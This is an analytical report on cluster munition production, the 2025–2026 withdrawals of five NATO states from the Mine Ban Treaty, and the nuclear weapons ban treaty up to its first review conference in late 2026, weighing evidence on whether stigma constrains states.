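American forces have nevertheless used the weapon very little since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States and Britain fired nearly 13,000 cluster munitions containing up to 2 million bomblets. The only confirmed American use since then has been the 2009 missile strike in Yemen. Stigma may have contributed to the decline, but so did guided bombs, which can hit individual targets without covering a wide area. Cluster munitions, like landmines, also had little advantage in the campaigns against insurgents that followed the invasion.

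Pressure from allies had a clearer effect. By the end of 2010, the United States had removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain, which had both joined the convention and did not want the weapons on their territory. But the move did not reduce the number of cluster munitions the United States could use elsewhere.

Textron made the last cluster bomb in production in the United States, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which officials thought met the 1 per cent standard. Human Rights Watch found that some had failed in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition had used them. In May 2016, the Obama administration suspended cluster munition deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Three months later, Textron announced it would stop making the bomb, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for the foreign sales the product depended on.

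Campaigners had also pressed banks and pension funds to drop Textron, but the company's own explanation was about exports. The American armed forces had stopped buying the bomb years earlier, and concern about civilian deaths in Yemen closed one of the few remaining markets. Stigma therefore probably sped up the end of a business that was already weak.

Saudi Arabia responded more narrowly to the same criticism. In December 2016, after months of denials, the Saudi-led coalition admitted using British-made cluster bombs in Yemen and said it would stop using that type. Human rights groups documented its use of Brazilian-made cluster rockets early in 2017.

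In a September 2025 press release, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) offered a further sign of stigma: Israel and Cambodia, both non-parties, had protested when they believed others had used cluster munitions against them. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a government under attack has every reason to condemn the attacker's weapons. Israel complained about Iran in June 2025 and signed a contract to produce cluster munitions three months later.

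### New production

The Israeli contract, signed in September 2025, covers three years of production for the US Department of Defense. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. The contract reversed one of the clearest gains among non-parties and gave the United States a foreign supplier nine years after Textron left the business. The coalition also found signs that the United States intends to resume production at home.

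Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the coalition's report, lists 18 countries outside the ban that make cluster munitions or have not ruled it out. The coalition found evidence of new production in nine of them, up from four a year earlier: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Better information may account for part of the increase. Ukraine, for example, joined the list of 18 because of newly examined evidence of a missile test in 2019.

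Some producers are looking for foreign buyers. Indian and South Korean companies promoted cluster munitions at the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris in June 2024, although French law and the convention both prohibit such promotion on French territory.

The United States has moved away from the convention in its diplomacy as well as its procurement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its annual resolution supporting the convention with 138 votes in favour, 25 of them from non-parties. Only the United States and Russia voted against it, the United States for the first time since the annual resolutions began in 2015.

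### The Vientiane conference

The convention's parties held their third five-yearly review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Laos has more unexploded bomblets than any other country, left by American bombing more than fifty years ago. Delegations came from 74 of the 112 parties and from 17 observer states, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*. The parties unanimously adopted a review of the previous five years, a political declaration, and an action plan for 2027 to 2031 with 43 measures on membership, clearance, help for victims and other duties. The plan goes further than its predecessor on environmental risks in clearance work, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

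A July draft of the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) condemned use "by any actor, under any circumstances" and called for investigations of recent allegations, but named no user or supplier. It also expressed deep regret over Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention, the first by any state, which took effect in March 2025. A Cambodian official said afterwards that the conference had condemned any use by any party.

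Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have not always agreed easily on wording that condemns use of the weapons. At their annual meetings from 2017 to 2019, they condemned use "by any actor", but the official record notes reservations, as the convention's *Annex III Language adopted by past CCM formal meetings* (2021) shows.

The July draft said that membership had grown more slowly than the parties had hoped. Only Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu had joined since the previous review conference. Timor-Leste signed a declaration in Vientiane that it intends to join, but it has no known cluster munitions. Shortly before the Vientiane conference, Fahad Ahmed, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, had said that the convention needed "most big military powers" to join, but none of them announced there that it would.

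## Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition bans

No state had left either the Convention on Cluster Munitions or the Mine Ban Treaty until March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect. Over the next year, Lithuania and four other NATO members that border Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
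| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left only the landmine ban, because they had never joined the cluster munitions convention. The withdrawals from the landmine ban raised the number of NATO's 32 members outside it from one, the United States, to six.

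On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister announced the same plan two weeks later. All five parliaments had approved withdrawal by the end of June. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the process formal but rushed.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June proposing that Ukraine withdraw as well, but a state at war cannot leave the treaty. On 18 July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ends.

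### The rules for leaving

Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a party can withdraw six months after it notifies the UN, and it must explain its reasons in full. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The cluster munitions convention has the same rule. A state that leaves must still obey the general laws of war.

The conflict rule stops a government from dropping the ban just when it most wants the weapon, so a government that fears a war has a reason to leave early. The Estonian think tank ICDS argues that Ukraine's predicament helps explain the five exits, because the governments wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. A state that waited until Russian troops were massing on its border might be at war before its notice period ended.

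Ukraine bases its case for suspension on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend or leave some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says that when it joined the landmine ban, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Ukraine argues that Russia's invasion removed the basis on which it joined the ban.

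The main objection to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban is that the treaty was written for war. It forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and says what happens when a state at war tries to leave. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only if a change of circumstances has radically transformed a state's obligations, and Ukraine's obligation not to lay mines in wartime is the same as when it joined. ICDS, which is sympathetic to the five departing states, thinks suspension might be possible in principle but finds Ukraine's argument difficult to sustain.

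The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the use of Article 62 during armed conflict. This argument is weaker because Article 73 leaves the matter open. It provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

The other parties sided with the critics. At their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). A legal case against Ukraine would be harder to bring because, as ICDS explains, a party that had suffered no harm itself would first have to establish that Ukraine owes its obligations to every other party.

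### The case for leaving

The departing governments argue that the treaty would restrict only the defender in a war with Russia, which never joined the ban and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) argues more generally that norms work only where states have a stable security environment and some reciprocity. The defence ministers also named Belarus as a threat. Belarus is a party to the landmine ban, but Russian troops could attack from its territory, as they did in 2022.

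The governments then argue that their geography makes this restriction harmful to their defence. The Baltic states have small territories, few soldiers and long borders, and they would need to delay an invading army until NATO reinforcements arrived. Minefields slow an army and steer it towards ground that artillery and drones already cover. ICDS's main example is the Surovikin Line, more than 800 kilometres of Russian trenches, obstacles and dense minefields that helped to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

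Mines might also help prevent a war. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and they plan to lay antipersonnel mines there only if fighting breaks out. ICDS argues that announcing this plan already complicates Russian planning and shows that these countries are ready to fight.

This argument needs evidence about antipersonnel mines in particular, but ICDS's military lessons from Ukraine concern landmines in general, including the antivehicle mines that the treaty has always allowed. The Surovikin Line shows that minefields can help to stop an attack when trenches and guns support them, but not how much weaker the line would have been without antipersonnel mines. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026) reports a similar complaint about Poland's decision from Adam Ploszka of Amnesty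 International, who said that nobody had presented data during the withdrawal process to show that these mines had stopped Russian forces. The best reply, which American officials gave in 2024, is that Russian infantry were advancing on foot, and antivehicle mines do little against them.

Armed forces in three of the five countries had recently said that they could manage without the weapon:

- **Finland, June 2022.** The Finnish Defence Forces said that they did not see antipersonnel mines as "a critical and necessary capability". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was already under way.
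- **Latvia, January 2024.** A military assessment advised against withdrawal. The commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did not work against mechanized infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people.
- **Estonia, December 2024.** The commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave. The defence ministers recommended leaving three months later.

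These statements are awkward for the governments, but they don't prove that mines are useless. The officers spoke while the treaty still bound their countries, and a commander who has planned for years without mines has some reason to say that the plans work. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat, but that leaving would let it prepare for changes in more varied ways.

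### The answers on civilian harm and military value

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, rejects the idea that modern mines are safe for civilians. Some self-destructing mines fail to destroy themselves, and others can do so while people are nearby. ICRC's *These weapons belong in the past* (2026) reports that civilians made up 90 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2024. That figure is a poor guide to the danger civilians would face from a fenced and guarded minefield on NATO's border, since many of those casualties came from improvised mines and from weapons left over from old wars.

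In *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, Wareham and Lodenius (2025) found little public discussion in the five countries of where armies would use the mines, and none of how they would mark and fence the minefields and keep civilians out. The countries' own citizens would be most at risk. Local authorities in Finland and Poland still get requests to clear explosives left over from the Second World War.

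Wareham and Lodenius also point to a substitute. The Finnish company Insta makes a munition that can be placed on the ground or dropped from a drone, and that explodes only when an operator pushes a button. The treaty allows it because the victim does not set it off. Somebody has to watch the ground and decide when to fire, so it is a greater burden on a small army than a mine is. But according to Kalniņš, minefields also need constant watching, which narrows the difference.

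The remaining parties objected to the exits but penalized no one. At least 22 of them expressed concern in June 2025, as did the African Group, which warned that leaving would weaken confidence in the treaty. Canada regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's behaviour. At their December meeting, the parties expressed "regret" in the final report and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said afterwards that this wording was too weak.

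### Neighbours that stayed

Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and Norway is the only one still in the landmine ban. Norway was among the 22 parties that objected to the withdrawals. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them.

Norway helped organise both bans, so it had more invested in the norm than its neighbours did. It also has less use for mines, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway's decision to stay could therefore reflect either the stigma attached to the weapon or little need for it.

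Lebanon joined the landmine ban during a conflict. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, cites this as evidence that a threatened state can choose to strengthen the rules, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). It is some evidence that not every government drops the norm when it feels unsafe. But Lebanon is not known to have built its defence plans around mines, so it probably gave up less by joining than Finland would have by staying.

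### Production, training and use by late 2026

Poland has moved fastest. Early reports in March 2025 gave a figure of about one million mines for its borders. By November 2026 it intended to buy almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, and production could begin by the end of the year, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Based on the campaign's estimates of other countries' stocks, only Russia would have more. The planned purchase would equal more than a quarter of the 55 million mines that parties to the treaty have destroyed since 1999. The National reports that Polish officials have talked about exporting mines to allies.

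Other plans are smaller or have slipped. In July 2025, officials expected Finland and Lithuania to start producing mines in 2026 (Lehto, 2025, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*). According to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, Finland now plans to start making one million mines in 2028, although its army was due to start training conscripts to use them in 2026. Lithuania has been discussing production with Poland and Ukraine, and Latvia wants to buy mines with European Union funds. Human Rights Watch does not list Estonia among the states that have said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

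*Landmine Monitor 2026* does not list any of the five states that left the landmine ban among those that used antipersonnel mines. No other state has left the ban. Even after Lebanon's accession, it has four fewer parties than at its peak in 2025. Lithuania is still the only state to have left the cluster munitions convention.

### Two readings of the exits

The withdrawals are evidence against the critique that these treaties bind only states with nothing to give up, because a government has little reason to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict anything it wants to do. Finland had destroyed a million mines by August 2015 and Poland more than a million by April 2016, and both now want to replace them.

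However, these countries gave up less when they joined. Finland and Poland waited until 2012, when they were confident that their armies could find alternatives to mines, the kind of selection von Stein described. Poland had stopped making antipersonnel mines in the mid-1980s, so many of the mines it destroyed were probably about thirty years old. The Baltic states had few mines or none, and Lithuania is not known to have held any cluster munitions.

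For a decade, the ban had made little difference to these five states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the ban began to rule out weapons that they might otherwise have bought. The treaty may therefore have constrained them most in the three years before they gave notice.

The exits also seem to count against the idea that stigma lasts. The five states had belonged to the treaty for 13 to 22 years. They had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. If they had internalized the norm, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, a return to mines should have been hard even to propose. All five parliaments approved withdrawal within about three months of the ministers' recommendation.

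The withdrawals pose a difficulty for campaigners, who say antipersonnel mines have little military value. If they are right, stigma failed to outweigh even a small advantage. If mines are very useful, the campaigners are wrong about military value, but the failure is less surprising, because modest stigma was never likely to stop a government that feared invasion. Wareham and Lodenius suggest that the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do everything possible to defend their countries. If so, the stigma looks even weaker, since the governments expected to gain politically by readopting a weapon they had called inhumane.

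Some of the stigma seems to have survived. The five governments followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, as Canada did when it left the Kyoto Protocol, and said they would keep to the laws of war. Finland promised to keep supporting mine clearance abroad, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*. This is weak evidence, because these promises require little and a state at peace gives up little by keeping its mines in storage. A better test will come if Poland receives its mines while still at peace, because Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying them along the country's borders.

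## The nuclear weapons ban without any nuclear-armed state

Unlike the landmine ban, which eventually stopped Finland and Poland from buying weapons they wanted, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has never stopped a member from acquiring nuclear weapons it wanted for itself. It can therefore reduce arsenals only by influencing governments that reject it.

### What the treaty forbids

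A party to the treaty may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. It may not use them, threaten to use them, let another state station them on its territory, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do these things. According to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), parties can't exempt themselves from any article. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, twice as long as under the landmine ban, and must stay if it is at war when the notice runs out.

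The ban's rules on threats and encouragement go further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which nearly all the parties had already joined. These rules matter most to countries under a nuclear umbrella, which a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A government that relies on this promise wants its ally to threaten nuclear use on its behalf, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

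The treaty does not forbid alliances as such. Kazakhstan has a military alliance with Russia, the Philippines and Thailand have defence ties with the United States, and all three are parties. But no NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia, all of which count American nuclear weapons as part of their defence.

### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining. An international authority would then verify that its weapons programme was gone. The state would also have to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections thorough enough to give credible assurance that it had no undeclared nuclear material.

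A state can also join while it still has nuclear weapons. It must take them off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. The plan must be legally binding, have a timetable, and cover the factories and laboratories as well as the warheads. The state negotiates the details with the international authority, and the other parties approve the result. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties gave states up to ten years to destroy their weapons and gave states that host another state's weapons 90 days to have them removed.

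The treaty leaves the parties to choose the authority, and they have not done so. In the action plan they adopted in Vienna, they promised only to discuss it further. In September 2026 they were still debating which institution and what technology to use, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the review conference.

### Membership

At the end of November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not yet ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN News report. The yearly figures in the table are based on ratification dates listed by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, whose list runs to March 2026. The 75th party joined between March and September.

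| Year | New parties | Total at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 16 | 19 |
| 2019 | 15 | 34 |
| 2020 | 17 | 51 |
| 2021 | 8 | 59 |
| 2022 | 9 | 68 |
| 2023 | 1 | 69 |
| 2024 | 4 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1 | 74 |
| 2026, to November | 1 | 75 |

The ban passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of about a third of states in 2022, but no cascade of new members followed, and only seven more states have become parties since. One explanation is that most states that could join without giving up much have already done so, though some states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear umbrella have not joined either. Brazil, for example, helped lead the negotiations and signed on the first day but has not ratified.

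South Africa and Kazakhstan have the most direct experience of disarmament of any parties to the ban. South Africa built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory, which Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* calls the world's fourth-largest arsenal. Both governments disarmed in the 1990s or earlier, so the ban didn't cause either decision.

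### Delegitimize first, disarm later

The treaty's designers hoped that stigma would come first and disarmament later. In their 2022 declaration, the parties spoke of "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons" and of building a peremptory norm, a rule of international law from which no state can exempt itself. The action plan therefore treats both spreading the arguments behind the treaty and gaining new ratifications as part of expanding membership.

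A rule becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as peremptory. The nuclear weapons ban is far from that level of acceptance, because nine nuclear-armed states and more than thirty of their allies oppose it.

The declaration also compares the ban to the older prohibitions on biological and chemical weapons. The comparison supports the argument about stigma in one respect, since few governments now admit to wanting either weapon. However, the United States and the Soviet Union helped to write both treaties, and the United States had decided to give up each weapon before the treaty banning it took effect. The two treaties are therefore poor evidence that a ban can start without the main owners of a weapon and win them over later.

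### The objections and the replies

In July 2017 the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend to ever join the ban. They argued that it ignored the security problems that make nuclear deterrence necessary. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, made a similar argument in parliament on 25 November 2026. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that he said NATO must keep a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia has nuclear weapons, and that joining the ban would conflict with Norway's duties to the alliance.

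The parties reply that deterrence is itself the danger. At their third meeting, in March 2025, they declared that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the review conference, said that the idea of keeping the weapons forever without using them "defies credibility".

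Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, as supporters of deterrence can point out, but that record is consistent with either a low or a fairly high risk. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent every year, the world would have a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it for 81 years (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44), and nuclear use would be more likely than not over the next 81. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be 92 per cent. So we can't tell from the record whether deterrence is safe enough. We also can't tell whether disarmament would be safer, because nobody knows how many large wars nuclear weapons have prevented.

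Allied governments also worry that a successful campaign might disarm only one side, because stigma works through voters, journalists and investors, who have more influence in Washington, London and Paris than in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Supporters can fairly answer that the treaty doesn't require any state to disarm alone, since Article 8 lets the parties negotiate additional protocols on eliminating arsenals, and several nuclear-armed states could agree to join together. But the worry remains, because the pressure to join would still be uneven.

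Critics say the ban lacks the means to check compliance. Parties with no nuclear weapons to give up must keep their existing inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and those without one must accept the agency's standard agreement. The treaty does not require all of them to adopt the stronger inspections that the agency developed after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The authority that would verify disarmament under Article 4 does not exist yet, so a nuclear-armed government can't know who would inspect its rivals.

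The parties argue that they could hardly design inspections of warheads without the states that own them, and that the NPT has no procedure for verifying disarmament. The ban also sets a higher standard for former nuclear-armed states than for other members. Even so, a government deciding whether to give up its arsenal would need much more than the treaty now offers. This gap has had no practical consequences only because no nuclear-armed state has asked to join.

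**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** NATO said in 2017 that the ban "is at odds with existing non-proliferation and disarmament architecture" (quoted in Brown 2026, *An Analysis of the TPNW's Implementation and Potential for Impact*). Critics feared that a rival treaty would divide the NPT's members or give some of them an excuse to leave. Article 18 of the ban added to their suspicion because it protects obligations under earlier treaties only where they are "consistent with the Treaty". Critics read this as placing the ban above the NPT.

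The ban's parties call the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and say the ban helps carry out the NPT's Article VI, which requires negotiations on disarmament. Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested nuclear weapons, told the 2022 NPT conference that the ban fills a "missing legal gap", according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

Events since 2017 favour the parties on this point. No state has left the NPT for the ban. The last three NPT review conferences ended without an agreed final document, but the ban caused none of these failures. The 2015 conference, held before the ban existed, broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle in May 2026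 was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it.

### Arsenals, spending and doctrine since 2021

Even if the designers are right, five years may be too short to see disarmament, because governments plan submarines and missiles decades ahead. But a theory that predicts results only in the distant future is hard to test, so it matters whether the earlier steps are happening.

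The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 13,080 nuclear warheads in January 2021, the month the ban took effect, and 12,241 in January 2025, the figure given in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The decline came from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, so it is not evidence for the ban. The number in military stockpiles stayed at roughly 9,600. China's arsenal grew from about 350 to about 600 over the same four years, and Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal from 225 to 260 two months after the ban took effect.

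The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states increased their spending on nuclear weapons from $72.6 billion in 2020 to about $100 billion in 2024. That is a rise of 38 per cent, or about 14 per cent after adjusting for American inflation. The estimates for China, Russia and North Korea rely heavily on guesswork, but there is no sign that spending has fallen.

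Official doctrines have moved the same way. Russia announced in 2023 that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in November 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in New York in November 2026 that nuclear weapons were "increasingly prominent" in security doctrines and political rhetoric, Africanews reported. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Japan is considering an emergency exception to its rule against bringing nuclear weapons into the country, one of three principles it has held since 1967.

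No nuclear-armed government has cited the ban as a reason to buy fewer weapons or to limit their role. The ban may still have had some effect, since arsenals might have grown faster without it.

Chinese leader Xi Jinping came closest to the language of the ban when he met the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Asagiri, citing ICAN, reports that he said nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". He had used similar words in Geneva in January 2017, six months before states adopted the ban. China has supported complete prohibition in principle for decades while enlarging its arsenal. In their joint declaration, the three leaders promised only dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

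### The condemnation of nuclear threats in 2022

The best evidence for the designers' theory comes from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Russian leaders repeatedly hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the parties to the ban condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit". That November, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible" in a text that Russia accepted.

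Campaigners see the ban's influence in this wording, and the connection is plausible. Indonesia, which had signed the ban, chaired the summit, and Mexico and South Africa, both parties to it, took part. The declaration was also broader than the usual statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, because it covered threats as well as use.

The G20 statement has other possible explanations. The United States and its allies wanted to isolate Russia, and China had its own reasons to fear a nuclear war in Europe. The statement also required no change in anyone's forces. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat, so the governments that accepted the statement either meant something narrower by "threat" or did not intend to follow it. Russia kept making threats afterwards. It has not used a nuclear weapon, but the danger of retaliation, China's opposition and the doubtful military value of a nuclear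 strike could each explain that.

The parties' own condemnation also had a weakness, because it did not name Russia. The omission helped states with very different relations with Moscow agree on a text, but it spared the government whose threats had prompted the discussion direct criticism. Supporters can reply that a norm against all nuclear threats is worth more if it doesn't depend on who makes them.

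### Allies and neutral states

The treaty lets non-parties attend its meetings as observers, who can speak but not vote. If stigma were weakening allies' support for nuclear weapons, one might expect more of them to attend. A few did at first, including Germany and Norway, which both sent observers in 2022 and 2023. Norway stressed in 2023 that attending was not a step towards joining and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrent.

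Norway and Germany both stayed away in 2025. Eide later attributed Norway's absence to heightened threats and the need for unity in NATO, and Teige reports that no Norwegian delegation was present when the 2026 review conference opened. Germany told the 2026 NPT conference that it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence within NATO and the European Union, according to IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons. Italy has never sent observers. Japan's foreign minister announced on 24 November 2026 that Japan would not attend the review conference either, Asagiri reports.

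Observing a meeting has almost no military consequences for a government, so these absences suggest that the treaty has less influence on allies than it had in 2022. They also suggest that allies take the treaty seriously enough to worry about how attending would look. Norwegian ministers have had to defend their choice in parliament. The treaty's designers hoped for this kind of domestic pressure, but so far it has not changed Norwegian policy.

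Sweden and Switzerland are a more revealing test than NATO's members, because neither belonged to a nuclear alliance in 2017 and both voted for the treaty. Sweden then asked a former diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study the consequences of joining the treaty. He advised against it in January 2019, and that summer the government announced it would not sign. Swedish newspapers had reported that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, warned Stockholm that signing could damage military cooperation. Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

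The Swiss government decided in 2018 not to join the treaty for the time being. Parliament asked it to reconsider, and in March 2024 the government reached the same conclusion. It doubted that a ban without nuclear-armed states would bring disarmament and thought joining would not serve Swiss security interests during a war in Europe.

Neither country had nuclear weapons to give up, but both could lose something by offending the states that did. The parties complained in 2022 that some nuclear-armed states were discouraging others from joining. The designers intended the treaty to put pressure on the major powers, but those powers can also pressure other states not to join.

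### Banks and pension funds

Some investors refuse to hold shares in companies that make nuclear weapons or their main components. Norway's state pension fund began excluding such companies in 2006, more than a decade before the treaty, so the ban can't explain its policy. The ban may have influenced ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, which announced in January 2018, half a year after states adopted the treaty, that it would sell its holdings. ABP cited changes in society and at the international level.

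ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX track these decisions in the report series *Don't Bank on the Bomb*. In their early 2024 report, they counted 287 financial institutions with substantial investments in 24 nuclear arms makers. A year later they counted 260, but the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held had risen from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the companies lose little unless so many investors refuse to invest that borrowing becomes expensive.

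No large manufacturer is known to have turned down nuclear work because it could not raise money. Most of these companies also sell aircraft, ships or electronics, and their nuclear customers are governments that pay reliably. Divestment has so far put too little economic pressure on companies to slow any country's nuclear programme, though it may still matter as a public statement that the weapons are unacceptable.

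### Victims, test sites and verification

The ban also covers harm from past nuclear explosions, which its members can work to repair without the nuclear-armed states. Each party must help people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other parties that are able to help must do so. Brown argues that these duties can produce results sooner than the prohibition can.

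The duty to help victims of nuclear testing falls first on the countries where the tests took place. Kazakhstan must care for people around Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, and Kiribati for people exposed to British and American tests. Under the treaty, a party that has tested nuclear weapons also has a responsibility to help, but none of the states that carried out these tests has joined.

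Kazakhstan and Kiribati have led work on an international trust fund to share the cost of treatment and clean-up. The parties have discussed the fund's purpose and structure since 2022, according to *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In 2025 they asked for a separate report with recommendations. Teige writes that this report proposes voluntary contributions but leaves a committee to negotiate the fund's rules, which would be adopted at a later meeting. Nearly six years after the treaty took effect, the fund had not paid for any treatment or clean-up.

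Brown had warned of this problem in May 2026, arguing that the parties could mistake procedure for progress if they counted reports and working groups rather than improvements in people's lives. She wanted the review conference to say clearly who was responsible for what and to put practical results ahead of procedural discussion.

This work has reached some states outside the ban. After Kazakhstan and Kiribati co-sponsored resolutions on victims and contaminated land, the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, called for a one-day international meeting on the subject. The draft final document of the 2026 NPT conference also mentioned the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing, which Inter Press Service described as a first. The influence is modest, since the conference never adopted the draft and nuclear-armed states can acknowledge old harm without giving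 up any weapons.

The parties have set up a Scientific Advisory Group, which studies the effects of nuclear weapons and technical questions about the treaty, including verification. Kawasaki expected the review conference to redefine the group's role and renew its membership. The group could prepare methods in advance for checking disarmament, but only a state with warheads could fully test those methods.

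### The first review conference

The treaty requires a review conference after its first five years in force, and that conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 30 November 2026. Representatives of more than 100 parties, signatories and observers attended, according to Báo Mới's *Khai mạc Hội nghị Kiểm điểm lần thứ nhất*.

They met after a bad year for other nuclear agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said this left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The NPT conference then failed in May.

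The NPT draft had become much weaker before it failed. The first version criticized the modernization and expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) records that the final version dropped both points, along with a reference to promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The final version kept a brief mention of the ban. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-armed states in the NPT worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing one another of causing the arms race. The ban may have made refusing to disarm more embarrassing, but not enough to stop them from removing those commitments.

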